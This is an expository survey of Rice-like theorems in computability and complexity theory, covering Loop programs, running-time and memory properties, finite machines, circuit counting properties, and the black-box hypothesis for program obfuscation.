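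Some extensional properties can be decided by reading a Loop program but not by running it. Hoyrup and Turetsky each found an example, refuting Matos's conjecture that there were none. The conjecture seemed plausible because, by the theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Tseitin, there are no such properties for always-halting programs in an ordinary language.

Hoyrup's counterexample is a property that depends on how well Loop programs can compress a function's outputs. In one version, a function has the property if, for every n, some Loop program with at most n + 100 symbols gives the same first n outputs. The program can be different for each n. The function that always outputs 0 has the property, assuming some Loop program of at most 100 symbols computes it.

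Suppose we have the text of a Loop program with 500 symbols. For n = 400 and above, the program itself is short enough to meet the condition, so we need to check only n below 400. For each such n, we list all the Loop programs with at most n + 100 symbols, run them on the first n inputs, and see whether one gives the right outputs. Loop programs always halt, so the check always finishes, and the property is decidable from the text.

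A black-box examiner cannot decide this property. Suppose the examiner is given the function that is 0 everywhere, tries only inputs below m, and answers yes. Only finitely many Loop programs have at most m + 101 symbols, so we can choose a number that none of them returns on input m. The function that returns this number on input m and 0 everywhere else has a Loop program and produces the same outputs on the inputs the examiner tried. But it lacks the property, because no Loop program with at most m + 101 symbols matches its first m + 1 outputs.

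If the always-halting programs are written in an ordinary language, the check might never finish, because some short programs in that language run forever and no algorithm can identify them all. A similar compression property is then semi-decidable from the text but not decidable, which agrees with the general theorem.

A black-box examiner who knows that the Loop program has at most 500 symbols can carry out the same check as a reader of the text. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, proved that knowing a size limit is enough to check every semi-decidable property of these functions. The proof is simpler than the one for ordinary languages. The examiner lists all the Loop programs within the limit and crosses off each one whose outputs differ from the box's. At the same time, the examiner runs the semi-deciding algorithm on the text of every program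 on the list, and accepts the box once each program has either been crossed off or passed the algorithm. At least one program on the list computes the box's function and is never crossed off, so the examiner accepts only if the function has the property.

Hoyrup then used this result to describe all the semi-decidable properties. They are built from conditions with two parts. The first part is a finite table that the function must match. The second is a computable limit h(n) that is nondecreasing and unbounded. For every n, some Loop program of size at most h(n) must give the same first n outputs as the function. A property is semi-decidable from the text if and only if an algorithm can generate a possibly infinite list of such conditions so that the functions with the property are exactly those that meet at least one of them. It is decidable if and only if both the property and its negation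 have such a list.

For example, the property f(0) = 3 corresponds to a list of conditions that all have the same table, which sends 0 to 3, and whose limits are n + 1, n + 2, n + 3 and so on. Every function with a Loop program meets one of these limits, so it satisfies a condition on the list exactly when it sends 0 to 3.

Suppose that P is semi-decidable from the program text. If a function has P, a black-box examiner who knows that some program of size at most k computes it can confirm P after seeing a finite table v of its inputs and outputs. Every function that matches v and has a program of size at most k has P, but functions that match v and have only longer programs may lack it.

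Only finitely many functions that match v have programs of size at most k. They all have P, so the examiner would also accept them if the known limit were k + 1, perhaps after seeing more outputs. Let r be a number of outputs that is enough for all of them. Any function whose first r outputs match those of one of these programs would then pass with the limit k + 1.

We can repeat this for k + 2, k + 3 and so on, each time requiring a longer run of outputs to match a program within the previous limit. A function that meets all these requirements passes with every limit from k upwards. One of these limits is correct for the function's own program, so the function has P. Together, the requirements make up the limit h(n).

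The same theorem holds for any collection of functions defined on every input, if an algorithm can list programs for all of them. Hoyrup's examples are the functions computable in polynomial time and those that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove are defined on every input. The algorithm that decides the property does not have to be written in the restricted language. An ordinary program can find the size of the shortest Loop program that matches a given list of outputs, but no Loop program can do this for every list.

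## Running time and memory as properties of a program

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that depend on how many steps or how much memory a program uses on a given input. Some of these properties are decidable, but many are not, and several theorems that closely resemble Rice's cover whole families of the undecidable ones.

### Fast functions and fast programs

"Sorting takes polynomial time" is a claim about a function, whereas "this program runs in polynomial time" is a claim about one program. The first means that at least one sorting program runs in polynomial time, even if others don't.

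The two programs from the first section that return 0 on every whole number n show the difference. The first stops at once, while the second counts to n squared before stopping. A number with d binary digits is at least $2^{d-1}$, so the count takes at least $4^{d-1}$ steps, which is more than any fixed power of d once d is large. Both programs have the property "some polynomial-time program computes the same function", but only the first runs in polynomial time.

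The property "some polynomial-time program computes the same function" is extensional, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem it is not semi-decidable either, because no function defined on only finitely many inputs has it. Its negation is not semi-decidable, since it holds for programs that never halt but not for all programs. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, point out that the usual complexity classes are also sets of functions. The classes are therefore extensional and unsuited to studying the resources that individual programs use.

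### What counts as a running cost

Manuel Blum gave two axioms in 1967 for what can count as a cost. Write $\Phi_p(x)$ for the cost of program p on input x. Then:

1. $\Phi_p(x)$ is defined exactly when p halts on x.
2. Some algorithm decides, for any p, x and m, whether $\Phi_p(x) = m$.

The number of steps satisfies both axioms, since we can run p on x for m steps and see whether it halts on step m. The number of memory cells also satisfies them, if we leave it undefined for runs that never end. To check whether a run uses exactly m cells, we follow it until it halts, uses more than m cells, or returns to an earlier state with the same memory contents. One of these must happen, because m cells can hold only finitely many contents.

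The value that a program returns satisfies the first axiom but not the second. We can change any program so that it returns 0 whenever it halts, so deciding whether the new program returns 0 would solve the halting problem.

The second axiom lets us decide whether a program stays within a fixed limit on a single input, because we can check each possible amount of time or memory up to that limit. Limits that apply to every input are harder to decide, because there are infinitely many inputs to check.

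### A hundred steps and polynomial time

Even so, we can decide whether a Turing machine halts within 100 steps on every input. The head starts on the first symbol and moves at most one cell per step, so in 100 steps it can read no further than the first 100 symbols. Two inputs that agree on those symbols lead to the same first 100 steps, so we only need to run the machine for 100 steps on each input of at most 100 symbols. If the input alphabet has two symbols, there are $2^{101} - 1$ such inputs, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$, which is far too many to try in practice.

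This argument depends on the machine reading one cell at a time. If a program could instead add or multiply whole numbers of any size in a single step, a short program could take several numbers, evaluate a polynomial on them, and loop forever if the value is 0. It would always halt quickly only if the polynomial equation had no whole-number solution. The negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem therefore implies that, for a large enough limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide whether a program always halts within that limit.

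Running in polynomial time is undecidable even for Turing machines. Given a program M and an input w, we can write a program that does the following on input y, where |y| is the length of y:

1. It simulates M on w for |y| steps.
2. If M has halted by then, it wastes $2^{|y|}$ steps.
3. It returns 0.

If M never halts on w, the program never wastes any steps and runs in polynomial time. If M halts on w after k steps, the program takes more than $2^{|y|}$ steps on every input y of length k or more, so it does not run in polynomial time. An algorithm that decided which programs run in polynomial time would therefore decide the halting problem. The property is not even semi-decidable, because an algorithm that semi-decided it would also semi-decide whether M runs forever on w, which no algorithm can do.

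Every program built this way halts and returns 0 on every input. Even an examiner who knows this in advance has no general way to decide whether such a program runs in polynomial time. If step 2 fills $2^{|y|}$ memory cells instead of wasting steps, the same argument shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program uses a polynomial amount of memory.

It does not help much to know that a program runs in polynomial time. The forum question *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?* asks whether an algorithm could at least find out, for such a program, whether its time grows no faster than $n^k$ for a given k. Emanuele Viola proved that none can. To see why for k = 2, let step 2 waste $|y|^3$ steps. The program then always runs in polynomial time, but its time grows no faster than $n^2$ only if M never halts on w. (A machine can carry out the simulation itself in quadratic time, even with one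 tape.)

*Polynomial Turing machines* (Spector, 2011) uses a similar construction that also covers the negation. Spector builds a machine from any program e. On an input of length n, the machine spends a total of n steps running e on 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, moving to the next number each time a run halts. If the last of these n steps completes a run, the machine idles for another $2^n$ steps.

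If e halts on every input, there are infinitely many lengths n at which a run has just finished, so the machine does not run in polynomial time. If e fails to halt on some input, the machine never gets past that input, so it skips the idling on all long enough inputs and runs in polynomial time. The machine therefore runs in polynomial time exactly when e is undefined on some input. As we saw earlier, neither that property nor its negation is semi-decidable, so the same is true of running in polynomial time. Spector also showed that an algorithm can translate either question into the other, so the two are equally hard.

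### Asperti's theorem

In 2008 Andrea Asperti proved a version of Rice's theorem that covers polynomial time and many other properties. Two programs have the same asymptotic complexity if, on large inputs, each uses at most a constant multiple of the time or memory that the other uses. A complexity clique is a set of programs that, whenever it contains a program, also contains every program that computes the same function with the same asymptotic complexity.

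The programs that run in polynomial time form a complexity clique. So do the programs that sort their input in time proportional to n log n, a property that involves both what a program computes and how long it takes. Every extensional property also gives a clique. The programs that halt within 100 steps on input 0 do not form one, because the set includes a program that takes 60 steps but excludes an equivalent one that takes 120.

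Asperti's theorem is that every non-trivial complexity clique is undecidable. It needs two assumptions about the programming language and the cost measure:

1. Writing one of a program's inputs into its text as a constant does not change its asymptotic cost.
2. Running one program and then another on its result costs about as much as the two runs added together.

With these assumptions, the proof of Rice's theorem works almost unchanged. That proof used a program N that, on input x, first runs M on w, discards the result, and then runs Y on x. Running M on w takes the same number of steps whatever x is, so if M halts, this adds only a constant to N's resource use. N then computes the same function as Y with the same asymptotic resource use, so it is in the clique exactly when Y is.

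If M never halts on w, then N never halts on any input. By Blum's first axiom, N's cost is then undefined everywhere, as it is for every other program that never halts. The clique therefore contains either all of these programs or none. As before, we choose Y to differ from them, so we could use a decider for the clique to determine whether M halts on w.

Asperti also adapted the Rice–Shapiro theorem to complexity cliques and used it to show that having polynomial complexity is not even semi-decidable. This agrees with the direct construction above.

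### Sets that contain one whole class and miss another

Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, view results of this kind as statements about ways of sorting programs into classes. For Rice's theorem, each class consists of all the programs that compute one particular function. The only decidable collections of whole classes are the one that contains every class and the one that contains none. Asperti's classes are smaller, because their members must also have the same asymptotic complexity.

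In 2019 Moyen and Simonsen proved a stronger theorem, which applies to both kinds of class. A set of programs is undecidable if it contains every program from at least one class and none from at least one other, even if it splits all the remaining classes. For example, the theorem covers the non-extensional property of a program halting when given its own text as input, because every program that always returns 1 has this property and every program that never halts lacks it.

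The theorem holds for any way of sorting programs into classes that has what Moyen and Simonsen call an intricated switching family. For each pair of programs a and b, the family contains an algorithm that turns any number x into a program. Some numbers give programs in a's class, others give programs in b's class, and no decidable set of numbers contains all of the first group and none of the second. It follows that no decidable set of programs contains all of a's class and none of b's. If there were such a set, the numbers that the algorithm turns into its members would form a decidable set containing all of the first group and none of the second.

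Baldan and colleagues show how to build such a family in any language where programs can branch without disturbing the classes. For each program x, they construct a new program that first runs x on input 0, then behaves like a if the result is 0 and like b if it is 1. This works because no decidable set can contain every program that returns 0 on input 0 and none that returns 1. If such a set existed, we could write a program that checks whether its own text is in the set, and returns 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. The set would then either contain a program that returns 1 or leave out one that returns 0, which contradicts the assumption.

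Baldan and colleagues also proved the converse. If every set that contains one whole class and misses another is undecidable, then a switching family exists.

### From cost to other features of a computation

In a second theorem by Baldan and colleagues, each program has a "meaning", such as the function it computes, the resources it uses, or both, and a rule determines when two meanings count as the same. Programs with the same meaning form a class. As before, a set of programs is undecidable if it contains all of one class and none of another, but the theorem replaces the switching family with two conditions.

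The first condition, which is close to Asperti's assumptions, is that we can put a preliminary computation with fixed inputs in front of a program, pass on its result, and get a program with the expected meaning. The second is that some interpreter preserves meanings. For asymptotic cost, this requires an interpreter that slows down each program by at most a constant factor, which may differ between programs. Baldan and colleagues accept that one-tape Turing machines have such an interpreter, but describe this as folklore for which they have no proper reference. Machines with several tapes seem not to have one.

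Under these conditions, Kleene's recursion theorem holds for meanings. If h is an algorithm that turns programs into programs, then some program a has the same meaning as h(a). So no algorithm can change the asymptotic complexity of every program, even if it can also change what the programs compute.

The undecidability theorem then follows by contradiction. Suppose a decidable set contains every program with the same meaning as p and none with the same meaning as q. Let h map each program in the set to q and every other program to p. Some program a has the same meaning as h(a). If a is in the set, h(a) is q, so a has the same meaning as q and cannot be in the set. If a is outside the set, h(a) is p, so a has the same meaning as p and must be in the set.

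Some features of a computation do not meet these conditions. Baldan and colleagues give one example, the number of different variables that a program accesses on each input. This number is defined even if the program never halts, so no program has a meaning that is undefined everywhere. But the first condition implies that such a program exists, because the preliminary computation might run forever. The theorem therefore does not apply.

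Some properties of this number are decidable and others are not. We can decide whether a program ever accesses a variable. Until it does, only its position in the code changes, so it must soon halt, access a variable, or return to an earlier instruction and repeat itself. But for large enough k, we cannot decide whether a program ever accesses more than k variables. A program could run M on w through an interpreter that needs only k variables, then access one more if M halts.

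Relations between variables are another example. Karr's algorithm takes a program in which every assignment is linear and every branch may go either way, and finds linear equations, such as 2x − 3y = 1, that always hold at a given point in the program. Markus Müller-Olm and Helmut Seidl showed that it finds the strongest such equations. No algorithm can do this if programs may also test whether two variables are equal. Baldan and colleagues proved that the assignments x := 0, x := y and x := y + 1, together with equality tests, are enough to compute every computable function. For such programs, no non-trivial relation between variables is decidable.

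### Where a checker must fail

The theorem about whole classes also implies that a decidable set containing one whole class must contain at least one program from every other class. Baldan and colleagues apply this to checkers that always halt and answer "yes" only when a program has a given property. Such a checker answers "no" both when the program lacks the property and when the checker cannot determine whether the program has it.

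One example is a checker for programs that output 0 on some input, which might help to find divisions by zero. It must answer no to every program that always returns 1. The programs that get a no form a decidable set, so this set contains at least one program for each computable function. The checker therefore wrongly answers no to some program that always returns 0.

Another example is a checker for programs whose running time grows at least as fast as $n^3$. It must reject every constant-time program, so for every other asymptotic running time, including exponential, it also rejects some program with that running time.

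A checker makes infinitely many mistakes in each class. If there were only finitely many, we could list them as exceptions, and the corrected checker would still be an algorithm. For example, suppose a checker for polynomial running time never certifies a program wrongly. Then for every polynomial-time program, infinitely many others compute the same function at the same asymptotic cost but are not certified, at least on machines with a suitable interpreter.

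So a "no" from such a checker gives, by itself, no certain information about the function a program computes or the time and memory it uses. This limit is stronger than the one in the section on Rice's theorem, which showed only that a checker must fail on at least one program.

### Exact time limits

A limit such as "at most 3n + 5 steps on every input of length n" does not give a complexity clique, because a program that takes twice as long may exceed it. Some exact limits are easier to check than polynomial time, as the decidable limit of 100 steps shows. Gajser (2013) worked out which ones in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, and the answer depends on how many tapes the machine has.

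For machines with several tapes, we can decide whether a machine keeps to a time limit exactly when the limit is below n + 1 steps for at least one input length n. Suppose the limit for inputs of length 7 is 7 steps. A machine that keeps to it never reads an eighth symbol, so it treats longer inputs in the same way, and a finite check is enough, as with the limit of 100 steps.

If the limit is never below n + 1, a machine has time to use its input as a clock. It reads one input cell per step while using another tape to simulate M on an empty input. If the machine reaches the end of its input first, it halts after n + 1 steps. If M halts first, the machine loops forever. The machine therefore keeps to the limit exactly when M never halts.

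Whether a machine always halts within $n^3 + 1$ steps on inputs of length $n$ is undecidable. The same question for $n^3$ steps is decidable because the answer is always no. That limit allows no steps on the empty input, and every machine takes at least one.

Gajser also considered questions that do not name an exact limit, such as whether a machine runs in constant time, meaning that it halts on every input within some fixed but unspecified number of steps. This is undecidable. Given a machine M, we can build another that simulates M for as many steps as its input has symbols, but stops early if M halts. The new machine runs in constant time exactly when M halts. The same proof method works for any collection of limits that includes arbitrarily large constants, so it also covers polynomial and exponential time. Constant running time is still semi-decidable, because we can check whether the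 machine always halts within 1 step, then within 2 steps, and so on.

| Property of a Turing machine | Semi-decidable? | Negation semi-decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps on every input | Yes | Yes |
| Runs in constant time | Yes | No |
| Takes at most $n^3 + 1$ steps on every input of length n | No | Yes |
| Runs in polynomial time | No | No |

Only the first of these properties is decidable. For the third, we can confirm that a machine exceeds the limit by finding an input on which it does.

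### Machines with one tape

A machine with only one tape must keep its clock and its simulation on that tape. *Verifying Time Complexity of Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2016) explains that this takes time of the order of n log n. The head sweeps back and forth over the tape, taking about n steps each way. The tape starts with about n marks, and each sweep erases all but a fixed fraction of them, so the marks last for about log n sweeps. The machine simulates at least one step of M for every two sweeps. Since log n grows without limit, the simulation will reach the point where M halts, if M ever does, on long enough inputs. So it is undecidable whether a one-tape machine keeps within a given time limit that grows at least as fast as n log n, unless the limit drops below n + 1 for some n.

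An algorithm exists for limits that grow more slowly than n log n, provided the limit itself is reasonably easy to compute. It covers linear limits and some slightly larger ones, such as $(n+1)\sqrt{\log(n+2)}$.

The algorithm uses crossing sequences. A crossing sequence lists the machine's state each time its head crosses a particular boundary between two cells. It contains all the information that the machine carries across that boundary. If the head moves at every step, the lengths of the crossing sequences for all the boundaries add up to the total number of steps.

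If a machine keeps to one of these slower-growing limits, its crossing sequences never exceed some fixed length, so only finitely many are possible. On a long enough input, two boundaries must therefore have the same sequence. We can cut out the piece of input between them, or insert more copies of it, without changing what the machine does elsewhere. Every long input is then a short input with short pieces inserted, so the algorithm only needs to find how much time the machine spends on each short input and each piece. The argument also shows that the machine runs in at most linear time, so no one-tape machine has a running time that grows faster than every linear function but more slowly than n log n.

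Gajser (2015), in *Verifying whether One-Tape Turing Machines Run in Linear Time*, proved that to check whether a one-tape machine with q states keeps within a linear time limit Cn + D, it is enough to test it on inputs up to a length of the order of $q^{2C}$. A more efficient test uses inputs of up to $D + 8q^C$ symbols, along with pieces of up to $D + 12q^C$ symbols that might be inserted into them.

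These lengths can be enormous. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time $Cn+D$*, considers a machine with 50 states and a limit of $100n + 1$ steps. The efficient test would then need inputs of up to about $6 \times 10^{170}$ symbols.

If C is at least 2 and D at least 1, the problem is co-NP-complete. A proof that a machine breaks the limit can therefore be checked in polynomial time, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide the question in polynomial time. For the limit 100n + 1, Gajser proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that even a machine that could guess a proof that the limit holds, and then only had to check it, would need time that grows faster than $q^{24}$.

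## Programs with a known limit on time or memory

Many questions that are undecidable for programs in general become decidable once we know a limit on the program's time or memory. It may be impossible to find out whether a program keeps within a limit, but we often know the limit in advance. For example, an operating system may stop every program after N steps, or a machine may have only a certain amount of memory.

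If a Turing machine always stops within N steps, we can learn everything about the function it computes from a finite number of runs, as with the limit of 100 steps in the previous section. This requires knowing N, not just that the program always halts.

### Counting configurations

A limit on memory is enough even if we have no limit on time. A machine's configuration is everything that determines what it does next, namely its internal state, the position of its head and the contents of its memory. A Turing machine with q states and m cells, each holding one of s symbols, has at most

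$$q \cdot m \cdot s^m$$

configurations. If it runs for this many steps without halting, it must have been in some configuration twice. Since the same configuration always leads to the same next step, the machine will then repeat the same loop forever. So we can decide whether it halts by running it for $q \cdot m \cdot s^m$ steps.

With 10 states, 20 cells and two symbols, that is 10 × 20 × $2^{20}$, or 209,715,200 steps, which a laptop can simulate in seconds. Each extra cell slightly more than doubles the number of steps.

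An ordinary computer with b bits in its memory and processor combined has $2^b$ configurations. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so a computer with that much memory has at least $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ configurations, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. If a computer had taken a billion steps per second since the Big Bang, the number of steps would have only 27 digits.

Most programs halt or repeat themselves long before they reach this limit. But some come close to it, such as a program that uses almost all its memory as a binary counter and halts after going through every value.

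The examiner can detect a loop without storing every past configuration by running two copies of the program, with one taking two steps for every step of the other. If the program loops, the two copies will eventually be in the same configuration at the same time. This takes only about twice the memory of the original machine, so the main obstacle is time.

The method also assumes that nothing outside the machine affects it during the run. A machine that keeps receiving new inputs can return to an earlier configuration and then do something different.

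### What undecidability still implies for finite machines

Undecidability matters in practice even though every real computer is finite, because the proof that the halting problem is undecidable also limits how fast any method can examine finite machines.

Suppose that a program H decides whether any program p halts on any input x within N steps, and that H always takes somewhat fewer than N steps. As before, we can write a program Q that takes a program p, runs H on p with p's own text as the input, loops forever if H answers yes, and halts if H answers no. We then run Q on its own text. If H answers yes, Q never halts, so H is wrong. If H answers no, Q halts within N steps, because H took somewhat fewer than N, so H is wrong again.

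Therefore, no general method for deciding whether a program halts within N steps can always be much faster than running the program for N steps. For example, the number $10^{30}$ has only 31 digits, but no general method can always decide in far fewer than $10^{30}$ steps whether a program halts within that many.

The same argument works for memory. A program that runs on a one-gigabyte computer and leaves a little memory free for Q's extra instructions cannot decide, for every program that fits on that computer, whether it halts. This agrees with the method above, which needed about two gigabytes.

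Undecidability also returns if we don't know how much memory a program will have. Every run that halts uses only finitely many memory cells, so a program halts on a machine with unlimited memory exactly when some finite amount is enough for it to halt. We can decide whether any particular amount is enough, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether such an amount exists.

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved a general version of this in 1950. He showed that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure consists of finitely many objects and the relations between them, and a first-order sentence makes statements about all or some of the objects. For any machine M, we can write a first-order sentence that describes a run of M, including the contents of each cell at each moment, and says that the run ends. This sentence is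 true in some finite structure exactly when M halts. If an algorithm could list the sentences true in every finite structure, we could semi-decide whether M runs forever by waiting for the negation of this sentence to appear in the list, but no algorithm can semi-decide this for every machine.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no algorithm can guarantee that an AI system is safe across all finite hardware. He accepts that safety is decidable for a single fixed finite system, though deciding it may take too much computation to be practical.

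### Circuits and their truth tables

For finite programs, then, the question is how much computation it takes to decide a property. Complexity theorists often study this question with Boolean circuits. A circuit has no loops. It takes n bits, combines them with AND, OR and NOT gates, and outputs one bit. We can convert any program that takes at most N steps on n-bit inputs into a circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of N, so results about circuits also apply to programs with a time limit.

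A circuit with $n$ input bits has a truth table with $2^n$ rows, one for each combination of bits. We can fill in the table by running the circuit on every combination, so any property that an algorithm can check on the finished table is decidable. The table has 1,024 rows for 10 input bits and about 1.3 × $10^{30}$ for 100. At a billion rows per second, the larger table would take about 40 trillion years to fill in.

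Reading the circuit might provide a shortcut. The circuit satisfiability problem is to decide whether a circuit outputs 1 on any input. A black-box examiner may need all $2^n$ queries, because the only 1 could come on the last input. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) points out that when the examiner can see the circuit, whether a polynomial-time method exists is exactly the P versus NP question. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Here, the certificate is an input on which the circuit outputs 1. We can translate every other NP problem into this one, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would show that P = NP.

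P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It said that there is some α > 0 for which 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for a simple type of formula, needs at least $2^{\alpha n}$ steps with n variables. The refutation does not show that P = NP, because an algorithm that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, for example, would refute the hypothesis but still not run in polynomial time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about circuits that add and multiply.

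All of this concerns the hardest cases. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that existing tools can often solve practical instances of problems like satisfiability. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is unlikely to improve on those tools, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm will never beat the standard method.

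### A version of Rice's theorem for circuits

Some non-trivial extensional properties of circuits are easy to decide. For example, to decide whether a circuit outputs 0 when every input bit is 0, we can run it once on that input.

Borchert and Stephan therefore studied counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Examples are having at least one such input, exactly seven, or an odd number. They proved that every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in UP. UP is the class of NP problems for which we can choose the certificates so that every "yes" instance has exactly one certificate. For example, to show that a number has a prime factor below k, we can use the complete list of its prime factors in ascending order as the certificate.

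To prove this, let A be the set of counts for which a circuit has the property. Since the property is non-trivial, A contains exactly one of ℓ and ℓ + 1 for some number ℓ. Given any UP problem, we build a circuit that outputs 1 on ℓ fixed inputs, and on one more input for each valid certificate. The count is ℓ + 1 if the answer is yes and ℓ if it is no, so deciding whether the circuit has the property solves the problem.

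If A is finite, we can choose ℓ to be its largest member. One or more certificates then take the count out of A, so the argument works for every NP problem. The same holds if A omits only finitely many numbers and ℓ is the largest of them. Other properties are harder to handle. If A is the set of odd numbers, for example, two certificates have the same effect as none.

In *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended the result to problems with at most k certificates, for any fixed k. Suppose A is the set of odd numbers and k is 2. We let the circuit output 1 on one input for each certificate and on another input for each pair of certificates. With zero, one or two certificates, the circuit outputs 1 on 0, 1 or 3 inputs, so this number is odd exactly when there is a certificate. For other sets A, Hemaspaandra and Rothe choose in turn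 how many inputs to add for each certificate, each pair, each group of three and so on, so that each possible total is in A or outside it as required.

A stronger result holds for any set A where an algorithm can quickly produce arbitrarily large numbers both inside and outside A. Deciding whether the number of inputs a circuit accepts is in A is then at least as hard as every problem in the class SPP. For each instance of an SPP problem, we can compute a number M such that the instance has M certificates if the answer is no and M + 1 if it is yes. The proof uses binary search to find a number u ≥ M that is outside A while u + 1 is inside. It then builds a circuit that accepts one input for each certificate and u − M extra inputs. This circuit accepts u inputs if the answer is no and u + 1 if it is yes, so the number is in A exactly when the answer is yes.

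Valiant and Vazirani's method extends the original result to all of NP if we allow random choices. It adds random conditions to a circuit so that, if the circuit outputs 1 on at least one input, there is a reasonable chance that exactly one such input remains. Borchert and Stephan's argument then applies, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any non-trivial counting property would give a fast randomised algorithm for every NP problem.

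### The black-box hypothesis

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proposed a conjecture now called the black-box hypothesis. It states that if a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can decide an extensional property by reading a circuit, then another such algorithm can decide it with only black-box access and an upper limit on the circuit's size. Each algorithm must be right with probability at least 2/3 on every circuit. For example, the property "outputs 0 when every input bit is 0" is easy to decide by reading the circuit, and a black-box examiner can decide it with a single query. Hoyrup and Rojas's result about size limits is similar, but their examiner has unlimited time.

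Proving the hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, an algorithm could decide circuit satisfiability in polynomial time by reading the circuit, but a black-box examiner cannot decide it in polynomial time.

If a perfect obfuscator existed, any property of a circuit's function that can be decided efficiently from its code could also be decided efficiently from black-box queries. Such an obfuscator would rewrite any circuit into one that computes the same function but whose code reveals nothing more to an efficient examiner than black-box queries would. A decider run on the rewritten circuit would still give the right verdict, so a black-box examiner could reach the same verdict. But Barak and colleagues proved that no efficient obfuscator of this kind works for every circuit. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse,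 even an obfuscator with unlimited time cannot work for every circuit.

Their proof uses circuits that reveal a secret to anyone who has the text of any equivalent circuit. In a simplified version, each circuit contains a random password α, a random reply β, a secret bit γ and an encryption key. It accepts five kinds of request:

1. Given a guess at the password, it returns β if the guess is α and 0 otherwise.
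2. On request, it returns α in encrypted form, one bit at a time.
3. Given two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, it returns the gate's output in encrypted form.
4. Given β in encrypted form, it returns α.
5. Given α, it returns γ.

An examiner who has the text works through the gates that handle the first kind of request, with the encrypted α as the input, and uses the third kind of request to get each gate's output. This produces β in encrypted form. The fourth kind of request then gives α, and the fifth gives γ. The method works on every circuit that computes the same function, however confusing its design. A black-box examiner has no gates to work through, and the encrypted bits look random, so the examiner can only guess α.

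This refutes a more general version of the hypothesis, which also covers examiners who have to be right only about circuits from a particular set. Here the set contains every circuit equivalent to one that Barak and colleagues built. If one-way functions exist, an examiner who reads a circuit from this set can efficiently find out whether γ is 1, but a black-box examiner can't.

To refute the original hypothesis, we would need a property that an efficient algorithm can decide for all circuits. The method for finding γ does not provide one. Outside the chosen set, it might give different answers for two circuits that compute the same function, and it may be hard to tell whether a circuit is in the set. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, described the original hypothesis as "still a major open problem". Researchers have settled some other versions:

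| Version of the hypothesis | Status |
|---|---|
| All circuits | Open |
| Only circuits from a particular set | False for some sets, if one-way functions exist |
| Read-once branching programs instead of circuits | False |
| Monotone read-once formulas instead of circuits | True |
| All circuits, but only examiners that are small circuits of constant depth | True |

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, explain the two cases with restricted programs. A read-once branching program is a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time and never tests the same bit twice in a run. A reader can easily find out whether it ever outputs 1 by looking for a path from the start to an exit marked 1, but a black-box examiner may need $2^n$ queries, where $n$ is the number of input bits. A monotone read-once formula uses only AND and OR and contains each input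 at most once. These formulas are simple enough for a black-box examiner to reconstruct one with about $n^2$ queries and then do anything a reader could.

Chapman and Williams proved the last version in the table with an argument much like the proof of Rice's theorem. Small circuits of constant depth cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose an examiner that is itself such a circuit could decide a non-trivial extensional property. For any string y, we can write a circuit that computes the parity of y, then behaves like a circuit with the property if the parity is odd and like one without it if the parity is even. The examiner's answer for this new circuit would give the parity of y. So this kind of examiner can't even decide whether a circuit outputs 0 when every input bit is 0.

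### Why the hypothesis is hard to refute

Impagliazzo and colleagues also gave evidence that refuting the original hypothesis would be difficult. For a given property, an input is sensitive for a function f if changing f's output on that input alone changes whether f has the property. A black-box examiner would have to check most of f's sensitive inputs. The property would therefore refute the hypothesis if an efficient algorithm could decide it by reading the circuit and some f with a small circuit had enough sensitive inputs.

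We could also use the property to decide whether a circuit C ever outputs 1. We apply Valiant and Vazirani's method to C so that, with some probability, only one input with output 1 remains. We then move this input to a random position and build a circuit that computes f with its output flipped at that position. If C never outputs 1, the new circuit still computes f, so the verdict stays the same. If C outputs 1 somewhere and exactly one such input remains, the verdict changes whenever the random position is sensitive. The more sensitive inputs f has, the fewer times we need to repeat this.

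For every non-trivial counting property, there is an f for which at least half the inputs are sensitive. If such a property violated the hypothesis, polynomial-size circuits could therefore solve circuit satisfiability. If fewer inputs were sensitive, but still exponentially many, the size of these circuits could grow faster than any polynomial, but it would grow more slowly than $2^{\alpha n}$ for every α > 0. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when circuit satisfiability is easy.

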